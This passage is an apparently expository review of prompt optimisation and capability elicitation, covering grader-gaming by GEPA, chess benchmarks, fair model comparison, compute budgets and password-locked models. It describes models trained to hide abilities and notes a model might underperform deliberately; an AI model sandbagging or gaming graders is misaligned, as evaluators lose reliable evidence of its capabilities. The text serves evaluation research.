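A program graded each answer on several features, including the accuracy of the results and the format. GEPA received the score for each feature and used these scores to infer some of the grader's rules. The style section of its prompt required a summary in one of two templates, specified the names to use for financial measures, and warned that violations would score zero.

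To find out how much this section contributed, Yang and Li deleted it and ran the rest of the prompt again:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---:|
| Original prompt | 0.704 |
| GEPA's prompt without the style section | 0.809 |
| GEPA's full prompt | 0.844 |

The section therefore added about 0.035, or a quarter of the gain. They call this part gaming of the grader and attribute the other 0.105 to better instructions, such as those that clarify accounting terms and give the order of the calculations.

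The split is less certain than it looks. With 20 test items, 0.035 is seven-tenths of one item. Repeated runs on the same day differed by no more than 0.007, but they used the same items, so they don't show how the result would change with new ones. Removing the section also lowered the grader's measure of accuracy from 0.687 to 0.617, while the format score stayed perfect. The section may have helped the model get the figures right, or the accuracy measure may depend on using the expected names. Deleting another section of similar length would have shown whether any cut has this effect.

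It is also debatable whether following the grader's rules is gaming. If the company wants a summary in one of two templates, the original prompt should have said so, and GEPA added the missing instruction. The template rule exploits the grader only if it raises the score without making the answer more useful. Yang and Li could have checked this by asking accountants to compare answers written with and without the style section.

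The other 0.105 isn't necessarily evidence of latent ability, since the accounting definitions may have told gpt-6 which of several conventions this task used.

### Searches that lowered the score

A search can also make a prompt much worse. Yang and Li tested their own method, which first changes the prompt according to a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses and then searches from there. On the financial task, the original prompt scored 0.667 with qwen3.8-flash. Three of five searches ended with scores of 0.13 to 0.14, and the other two reached about 0.57. On a task about extracting information from contracts, one search in three lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

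The searches that collapsed built prompts from a fixed set of parts, which the paper's abstract says prevents such collapses. But they started from an altered prompt, and when the same kind of search started from the original prompt, none of the 12 runs collapsed. The likelier cause is therefore the initial changes, which the search couldn't undo within its small budget.

Some apparent losses were unrelated to the prompt. The same prompt scored 0.87 on GPQA Diamond and 0.65 two days later. Further checks reproduced the earlier behaviour, so Yang and Li attribute the drop to a temporary change in the provider's service. They also found that a gateway, a service that passes requests on to models, had silently sent some of their gpt-6 requests to a different model during an outage. If an experimenter tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Wednesday, such a change could look like a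 large effect of the prompt. Experimenters should therefore run both prompts at the same time and record which model answered each request.

### Eight models at chess

The largest of these comparisons, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), compares six optimisers on eight models, with three searches for most combinations. It used 559 chess puzzles for the searches and another 559 for testing. Each puzzle requires one to five moves, and the model must get all of them right. The starting instruction was "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

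| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser's average | Significant gain |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | No improvement | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% | No |

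Flash Lite gained the most, 7.57 points, which moved it from third place to first. The weakest models had the most room to improve but gained little. GPT-5.6 Luna gained nothing, and one method, which added demonstrations without checking whether they helped, lowered its score by 8.5 points. A related method that did check kept the original prompt in all three searches.

The researchers made 43 comparisons and didn't correct for their number. If no optimiser had worked, about two would still have looked significant at the 5% level. Fourteen did, so the optimisers had some effect. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect significant gains but not significant losses, such as a loss like Luna's.

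The choice of puzzles is a more serious source of uncertainty. The tests are based on variation between runs, but every run used the same 559 puzzles. Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek each solved only 10 or 11 more puzzles with the new prompt. If DeepSeek solved 25 puzzles only with the new prompt and 15 only with the old one, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.15. Flash Lite solved about 42 more puzzles, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

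The table also takes the highest of up to six test averages for each model. If six equally good methods vary by 1 point from run to run, the highest of their three-run averages will be about 0.7 points too high, which is close to the whole gain for Claude Haiku and Muse Spark.

One of Flash Lite's three winning prompts was the original instruction plus three solved puzzles. Three examples can hardly teach a model much chess, so most of the necessary skill must already have been in its weights. The examples may have changed how the model attempted the task, or reduced its rate of illegal or unreadable moves, which was 4.9% with the original prompt. Lesort and colleagues don't report that rate on the puzzles with the new prompt.

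Most of the gains came on easier puzzles. On harder ones, which take three or more moves, the models got more individual moves right but rarely solved more puzzles, because one wrong move fails the whole puzzle.

### Using a prompt with another model or task

Lesort and colleagues also tested whether a prompt developed for one model helped the others. Of 49 combinations of prompt and model, 31 improved on the receiving model's starting score, 16 did worse and two stayed the same. The prompt developed for Jev, the second-weakest model, improved the scores of all seven others. It raised DeepSeek to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that DeepSeek averaged with its own best optimiser. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the other seven.

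Without Jev's prompt, the count is 24 gains, 16 losses and two ties, which is not clearly better than chance. Some of the gains may also be inflated, because the researchers chose each model's prompt by its best single score on the test puzzles and then measured transfer on the same puzzles. A prompt that happened to suit those puzzles on one model might suit them on another too. New puzzles would have avoided this problem, and the researchers had already written the program to collect them.

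Optimised prompts can transfer well between models, as when GPT-4.1 mini used prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes failures to transfer between models and between tasks as common. It links these failures to the combination of edit and task type, so an edit that helps with one kind of question may do nothing for another.

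Three of the models that improved in the chess experiment also played against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Each played up to ten moves from each of ten starting positions, three times with the old prompt and three times with the new one. The researchers measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. The average loss per move fell from 56 to 53 for Flash Lite, from 4,608 to 4,517 for DeepSeek and from 7,094 to 7,030 for Qwen, but none of these improvements was significant.

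This is weak evidence that the gains don't carry over, because the results varied so much that the experiment could have missed a substantial improvement. DeepSeek's average changed by several hundred points from run to run. DeepSeek and Qwen lost 15 of 60 games by checkmate instead of 23, but chance could explain the drop. The safest conclusion is that a better puzzle score doesn't establish better play.

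### Do stronger models gain less?

Several results suggest that elaborate prompts help weaker models more. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave models up to 20 instructions at once, such as a word limit, a fixed tone and a required number of citations. They then had a language model rewrite the list more clearly. With the rewritten list, the share of instructions followed rose by up to 11 percentage points for weaker models but hardly changed for stronger ones. *PRIME* (2026) reports that better prompts reduced the advantage of larger models on algorithmic tasks by about 60%. With an optimised prompt, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored 88.2%, and one with 27 billion scored 89.5%.

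Detailed rules can also harm a stronger model. In an experiment with AI tutors, *Geist in the Machine* (2026) reports that about 300 lines of instructions written for a weak model helped that model but made stronger ones worse. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, describes a similar reversal on GSM8K. He compared the bare question, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a longer prompt that told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and use no outside common sense:

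| Model and number of questions | Bare question | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o, 100 questions | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| gpt-5, 1,317 questions | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan's examples suggest that the rules stopped helping because a model that follows instructions more exactly may be more likely to follow a bad one. One question says that Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. Most people would take this to mean that Ben's phone is two years old. With the strict rules, gpt-5 added two years to the age of Suzy's phone and got the wrong answer.

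The evidence for this reversal is stronger on gpt-5 than on gpt-4o. With the strict rules, gpt-4o answered four more questions correctly than with the step-by-step prompt. Even if the rules caused no new mistakes, the p-value for that difference would be 0.125. On gpt-5 the difference is clear, with 79 mistakes under the rules and 48 under the step-by-step prompt. But gpt-5 also made 79 mistakes when given the bare question, so the rules removed the benefit of the simpler step-by-step prompt and did no net harm. Khan ran each prompt once. His identifier for gpt-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released a model of that name, so it is unclear which model he tested.

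Weaker models tend to gain more partly because a high score leaves little room for improvement. This isn't a general rule, since in the chess results the weakest models gained little and a model in the upper half of the table gained the most. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for software that takes a model through a written procedure. The software raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 6.4 points and lowered that of the weaker GPT-4o-mini by 26.4. After correction for multiple tests, only the drop was still significant.

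A prompt helps when it supplies or brings out an approach the model isn't already using, provided the model can follow it. A strong model may already do what the prompt asks, and a weak one may be unable to follow a complicated procedure. The largest gains should therefore come when a model can do what the prompt asks but wouldn't do it unprompted.

### Asking for shorter answers

Asking for brief answers can also change how models rank. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and picked out 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then asked three small and four large models to answer these problems briefly. The large models' average rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to about 81%. On the mathematics and science problems in this group, the large models overtook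 the small ones.

Hakim concludes that large models have superior abilities that their overlong replies obscure. The median reply did shrink from 197 tokens to 78, but there are two other explanations for at least part of the gain.

Some of the measured gain comes from selection. Hakim chose the problems because the large models had done badly on them with the original prompt, so some of those failures were bad luck with that wording. Almost any new wording would probably raise the large models' scores and lower the small ones'. The fairest comparison would use one ordinary prompt to choose the problems and a second to set the baseline. The reversals also rest on very few problems, 13 in mathematics and 11 in science.

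The answer format could also explain the gain. For multiple-choice questions, the original prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt asked for a letter and one sentence. The grader marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter. Multiple-choice questions made up 68 of the 115 problems, so some of the gain attributed to brevity may have come from clearer answers. The large models still scored 61.7% with a third prompt that asked for only the final answer, which is consistent with either explanation.

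A prompt that asked for a letter but allowed an explanation of any length would help separate the two. Hakim also didn't try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where it might have lowered the large models' scores by cutting useful reasoning. On the reading problems in his selected group, the brief prompt slightly widened the small models' lead.

### One prompt for all or one for each

These results leave open how to compare models fairly. A tester can give every model the same prompt, p₀, and choose the model with the highest score, S(M, p₀). Or the tester can find the best available prompt for each model, p(M), and choose the model with the highest S(M, p(M)).

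HELM's designers chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that people can use without "model-specific incantations", as Aali and colleagues explain. Most people never run a prompt optimiser, so a model that needs careful wording is less useful to them. A shared prompt also requires few resources, is easy to check and is hard for a developer to adjust in favour of its own model.

Sadjoli and colleagues argue that a company choosing a model for a particular job should test each candidate with its own prompt. The company will improve its prompt before it deploys the system, so it should compare the scores the models reach with improved prompts. The researchers add that models differ in the formats they handle best. A prompt written for one model and used for all can therefore look neutral while favouring that model.

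The best prompt for each model is hard to define. No search can show that it has found the best one, and two searches with the same budget may not be equally thorough. GPT-4o wrote the feedback for every search in the SAP experiment, and that feedback may have helped some models more than others. It also graded the answers to two of SAP's business tasks, so its feedback may have led to answers that it would score highly. A developer with more money could also search for longer. Aali and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to game leaderboards unless prompts are standardised or the amount of searching is reported.

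A shared prompt is often unfair because it omits something every model should have received. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude trailed o3 Mini by 13 points with HELM's prompt and led by 0.6 when each had its best prompt. A single prompt that asked both models to reason was enough to remove the gap, with Claude scoring 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.2%.

Suppose that with a common prompt, model A reads 80% of the dates in the suppliers' emails correctly and model B reads 72%. After a separate prompt search for each model, A scores 84% and B scores 90%. The company finds a line in B's prompt about putting the day first, which A's search missed. When it adds the line to A's prompt, A scores 91%. The line supplied a fact about the suppliers, so comparing the models without giving it to both would have measured which search happened to find it.

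It is fairer to give every model the same complete description of the task, including the necessary facts, the answer format and permission to reason. The tester can then run the same prompt search for each model, several times and with the same budget, and keep the common prompt if the search doesn't beat it on validation items. Any useful fact found in one model's prompt should go into all of them. The score with the common prompt is more useful to ordinary users, but a company that will optimise its own prompt needs the score after the search, so it would help to publish both along with the search budget.

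The choice of how to compare models matters most when their scores are close. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that in a mathematics competition for AI systems, with eight attempts per problem, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 39.3 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 31.0. Changes to the prompts moved the scores by no more than about 2 points, so gpt-oss-120b would have come out ahead under either method of comparison.

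## What a failed search for a better prompt shows

None of the optimisers in the chess experiment improved GPT-5.6 Luna's average score. But a prompt developed for Jev 1.13, a much weaker player, did improve it, so the searches on Luna may have missed a good prompt.

A failed search for a better prompt shows only that the prompts tried didn't work with the grader and search budget used. It doesn't set an upper bound on what the model can do, because someone else may write a prompt that works. A successful prompt does set a lower bound, once the experimenter has ruled out luck and checked that the prompt didn't supply the answer.

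If the company that reads suppliers' emails misses a good prompt, it loses some savings. The consequences can be much worse when an evaluator has to decide whether a model can break into a computer network, because the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs if the search misses that ability. The evaluator also has to show that no prompt a user could plausibly find would work, whereas the company only needs to find one that does.

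### How much evidence a failure provides

Suppose that, before a search, the probability that a model has some ability is π. If the ability is there, the search finds it with probability d. If it isn't, the search produces a false success with probability f. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(able, after a success) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

P(able, after a failure) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

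With even odds at the start and a 2% risk of a false success, the results are:

| Chance that the search finds a real ability (d) | Probability of ability after a success | Probability of ability after a failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 94% | 42% |
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

A failed search is strong evidence only when d is high, whereas a success is strong evidence even when the search is poor. The evaluator can't learn d from an ordinary search.

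For a test with a single prompt, d can be low. Faghih and colleagues also counted how often at least one paraphrase led a model to the right answer on a question it got wrong in the original wording. The TruthfulQA scores in the earlier table imply that this happened for roughly 30–40% of such questions with each of the five models, including GPT-4.1. A few of those right answers may have been lucky, but an evaluator who used only the original wording would have recorded all of these questions as failures.

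A small test also can't rule out a low success rate. If a model fails all 50 tasks with one prompt, its true success rate with that prompt could still be as high as 5.8%, by the same calculation as for 59 perfect answers. At that rate, a user who makes 100 independent attempts and can tell when one has worked would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 5.8% limit applies only to the prompt that the evaluator tried.

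### Failures caused by a small budget

A model may also fail because the test stops it too soon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave agents much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. One larger exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, needed at least 30 million. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take 14 hours.

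More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model reached its best score within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flat curve of score against compute may reflect a real limit, or a test procedure that doesn't let the model use the extra compute. Using the same procedure for every model makes the scores comparable, but they may all still be too low.

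These budgets make prompt searches on long tasks very expensive. GEPA needed 678 attempts to find its best prompts for the output-constraints task. The same number of attempts at 30 million tokens each would use about 20 billion tokens. An evaluator who can't afford that has to try fewer prompts or cut the attempts short, and either choice lowers the chance of finding the ability.

### Models with a hidden ability

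To find out how often a method misses an ability, researchers need models that they know have that ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a small set of examples). They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. Most of the training prompts without the password contained a wrong one, which taught the model to ignore other odd sentences.

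On one definition, a model has a capability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't provide the capability. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator would be reasonable, but a prompt containing a French dictionary would not. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out.

The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities without using the password, by fine-tuning the locked models on good solutions:

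| Task | Problems | Locked model | Solutions needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Few, but performance stayed well below the level with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | A few hundred |

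The shortfall on explaining faulty code probably came from the solutions rather than the locking. When the researchers used answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, performance came very close to the level with the password. MMLU needed more examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

When good solutions aren't available, an evaluator may still be able to recognise a correct answer, so the researchers also tried rewarding correct attempts. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code, but only if the locked model already gave a reasonable number of right answers without the password. In mathematics, where the imitated model was very weak, the locked model rarely produced a correct solution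 to reward, and the results were worse.

These experiments don't show how often a prompt search would recover a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts, and they warn that their models are therefore a poor test of prompting methods. However, they trained the MMLU model to stay locked when the prompt contained a correctly solved example, and they conclude that fine-tuning sometimes recovers an ability when demonstrations in a prompt don't.

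A perfect lock, which makes a model perform well only when the prompt contains a password, would defeat most prompt optimisers. Every prompt without the password would get the same low score, apart from chance variation, so the scores couldn't guide the search. Trying passwords at random wouldn't help either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10³² eight-word passwords. The password would still meet the definition of a reasonable prompt, since it contains no code or mathematics.

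Natural abilities may be easier or harder to find than those hidden in the locked models. They may be easier because many respond to a whole family of prompts, as arithmetic did to nine different phrases that encouraged reasoning, and a search can find such a family step by step. But the researchers had trained the locked models to perform their hidden tasks especially well, which may have made those abilities easier to bring out than natural ones. When they locked some very small models from the start of training instead of afterwards, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples, though the number was still small.

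### Does fine-tuning recover an ability or teach it?

If a model does well only after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it the task. The password experiments are good evidence against this, because the researchers knew beforehand what each model could do. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program. Training on one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password, although those models were less well locked to begin with.

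The researchers also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. After this training, the locked models were more accurate than Llama, though less accurate than with the password. Llama's answers couldn't have taught them to outperform Llama, so the extra accuracy must have come largely from the locked models' own weights.

Training on the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, even though it should have reinforced the lock. Almost any training may therefore loosen this kind of lock a little, but the effect was too small to explain the main results.

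Outside such experiments, nobody knows in advance whether the ability is there. A model with a latent ability and one with no ability can have exactly the same score before training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose telling them apart by how much information the model absorbs from the training examples. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. Their measure is

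EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average cost of an answer to a new question once training is over.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions at chance, so encoding each right answer takes 1 bit. After training on 1,000 examples, both give the right answer a probability of 93%, and encoding it takes 0.1 bits. Model A reached that level after two examples, while model B improved steadily over all 1,000. A's EDL is 2 × 0.9, or 1.8 bits, and B's is about 1,000 × 0.45, or 450 bits. The training probably brought out something A could already do and taught B something new.

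*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of models, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

A small EDL shows that the training supplied little information, but the model may still have lacked something essential before it. Suppose the task is to add a secret number between 1 and 1,024 to whatever number the user gives. A model that can add needs only one solved example to work out the secret number and get every later question right. The EDL is only 10 bits, yet the model couldn't have known the number beforehand. Donoway and colleagues also note that learning the answer format produces its own early improvement,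 which an evaluator could mistake for a recovered ability.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Researchers can also limit how many of a model's parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters.

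Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adjusted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training only 13 numbers. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers through the network. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to store a course in arithmetic or the answers to the 7,500 training problems.

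The size of this gain is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model's GSM8K score is 88.2%, which would make the gain less than 4 points. The lower baseline may partly reflect the prompt or the answer format. The harder MATH500 test provides better evidence. Training 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% after full training. The untrained and fully trained scores come from another team's work, so small differences in procedure may affect the comparison. Morris and colleagues add that the Qwen models' original training data may have included similar problems. If so, some of the gain could come from memory rather than skill at mathematics.

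The training method also mattered. Training 13 numbers on written solutions instead of rewards raised the model's GSM8K score only to 83%. The researchers think learning from a written solution uses capacity on details of wording, while a reward indicates only whether the answer was right. An evaluator who had tried only written solutions would have underestimated the model, and one who tries only one prompt optimiser might do the same.

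Fine-tuning can therefore check the result of a failed prompt search. If training on a few examples, or training only a few parameters, raises the score well above the best prompt's, the search probably missed an ability that was largely present. If extensive training also fails, the ability is more likely to be absent. The check needs a comparison model known to lack the ability. If the same few examples raise that model's score equally, both models are probably learning the task from the examples.

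### Can a thorough search set an upper bound?

Evaluators sometimes need to conclude that nobody will get much more out of a model than they did. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. If the model had the ability, the evaluators' methods would have brought it out on the test tasks.
2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones.
3. The evaluators had at least as much skill, money and access to the model as anyone likely to misuse it.
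4. The model and the methods available to users won't improve before the next evaluation.

The password experiments give some support to the claim that the methods would have worked, at least for fine-tuning on good solutions. The support is weakest for abilities that no human expert has, where the danger would matter most, because nobody can write good solutions for the model to learn from. Training on a weaker model's answers left the locked models well below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic trained Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. Training with rewards can help only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model might also underperform deliberately, which would make its failures even weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

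Test tasks may be harder than real ones for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a strict grader would fail a model for a badly formatted command that a real attacker could correct by hand. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check the transcripts of failed attempts for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. It also warns that the company running the model may be serving a degraded version. If evaluators remove these obstacles and make the test tasks easier than the real ones, a failure is much more informative.

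Whether the evaluators are better at finding prompts than other users depends on which users they are compared with. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes malicious users as varying in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A team of specialists may well outdo any one criminal, but all the users of a popular model together are much harder to outdo. If each of a million users independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a prompt that works, at least one of them will almost certainly find one, and that person can publish it.

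If a model's weights are public, users can fine-tune it, so a bound on its capability based only on prompts won't hold. Evaluators have to fine-tune it as well.

The assumption that nothing will improve can hold only for a while. AISI lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods among developments that can make an evaluation out of date. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can test the model again and add safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer can still retest the model but can't withdraw it.

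The argument is therefore strongest for a model that stays on its developer's servers, over a few months, against users with limited resources. For a model with public weights, the evaluators would have to anticipate every method that anyone might later invent, and no search can show that they have.

### Five to twenty times more training compute

One response to these doubts is to add a safety margin. AISI's protocol states that research has found elicitation gains comparable to increasing training compute by "between five and twenty times". The likely source is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey whose figures match. The survey covers prompting, tools, agent software, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. For each technique, it estimates

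compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that would have produced the same improvement without the technique.

The comparison for chain-of-thought prompting uses published results for Google's PaLM. On GSM8K, the technique improved the 62-billion-parameter version's performance more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about nine times as much training compute. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold on one set of language tasks, but only about twofold on two others.

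The survey found that most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold one. Since many of these estimates are also lower bounds, the survey doesn't support 20 as an upper limit. Its figure for InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is more than 3,900, based on how often people preferred the model's answers. But the same training brought no gain on many standard language tests.

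Some figures may also be too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their techniques look best. The chain-of-thought estimate was too high because the larger PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, and data from newer models gave much lower figures. Most current models reason without being asked, so they already have much of the gain from chain-of-thought. The range of 5 to 20 is a rough guide to how much the techniques of 2020–2023 could add to the models of that time, and only part of it came from prompts.

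Still, the estimate can be turned into a margin. Suppose a model's score on a set of dangerous tasks rises by 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Future techniques worth a factor of G would then add

12 × log₁₀ G points

or about 8 points for a factor of 5 and 16 for a factor of 20. If a score of 50% would be dangerous, the developer should introduce its safeguards at 42% or 34%. Davidson and colleagues recommend a buffer of this kind and give Anthropic's 2023 safety policy as an example. They also recommend testing with the best techniques already available, so that the buffer only has to cover later ones.

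Straight-line extrapolation may be inaccurate for long tasks because modest improvements in each step can multiply the overall success rate, as in the earlier five-step problem. That increase could eliminate a margin that looked comfortable.

### When to end the search

AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then look for glaring failures and fix them, try every prompting technique that might help, and report both what worked and what didn't. They still need a rule for when to stop.

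AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. It would set them by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can do have stopped getting harder as compute increases. This rule makes sense for compute, because the evaluator can keep raising the budget and watch the result, but it is less reliable for prompts because of the false plateaus described earlier.

The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: 2–5 tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the total for improving the prompt, and the last 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried and discarded. With 200 tasks, about 50 are left for the final score, and a prompt that fails all of them could still have a success rate as high as 5.8%. But if every prompt also failed all the other tasks, the search could not have selected a prompt that succeeded by luck. The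 evaluator can then count all 200 failures, which lowers the limit for the final prompt to 1.5%.

An evaluator can also test the search on tasks for which somebody already knows a prompt that turns failure into success, keeping that prompt hidden from the search. If the search finds a successful prompt for 18 of 20 such tasks, the estimate of d is 90%. A failed search for a new ability would then lower the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%, again assuming a 2% risk of a false success. With only 20 tasks, d could plausibly be as low as 72%, and the probability after a failed search would then be 22%.

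Even that may be too optimistic. The evaluator can only use prompts somebody has already found, which are probably the easiest ones to find.
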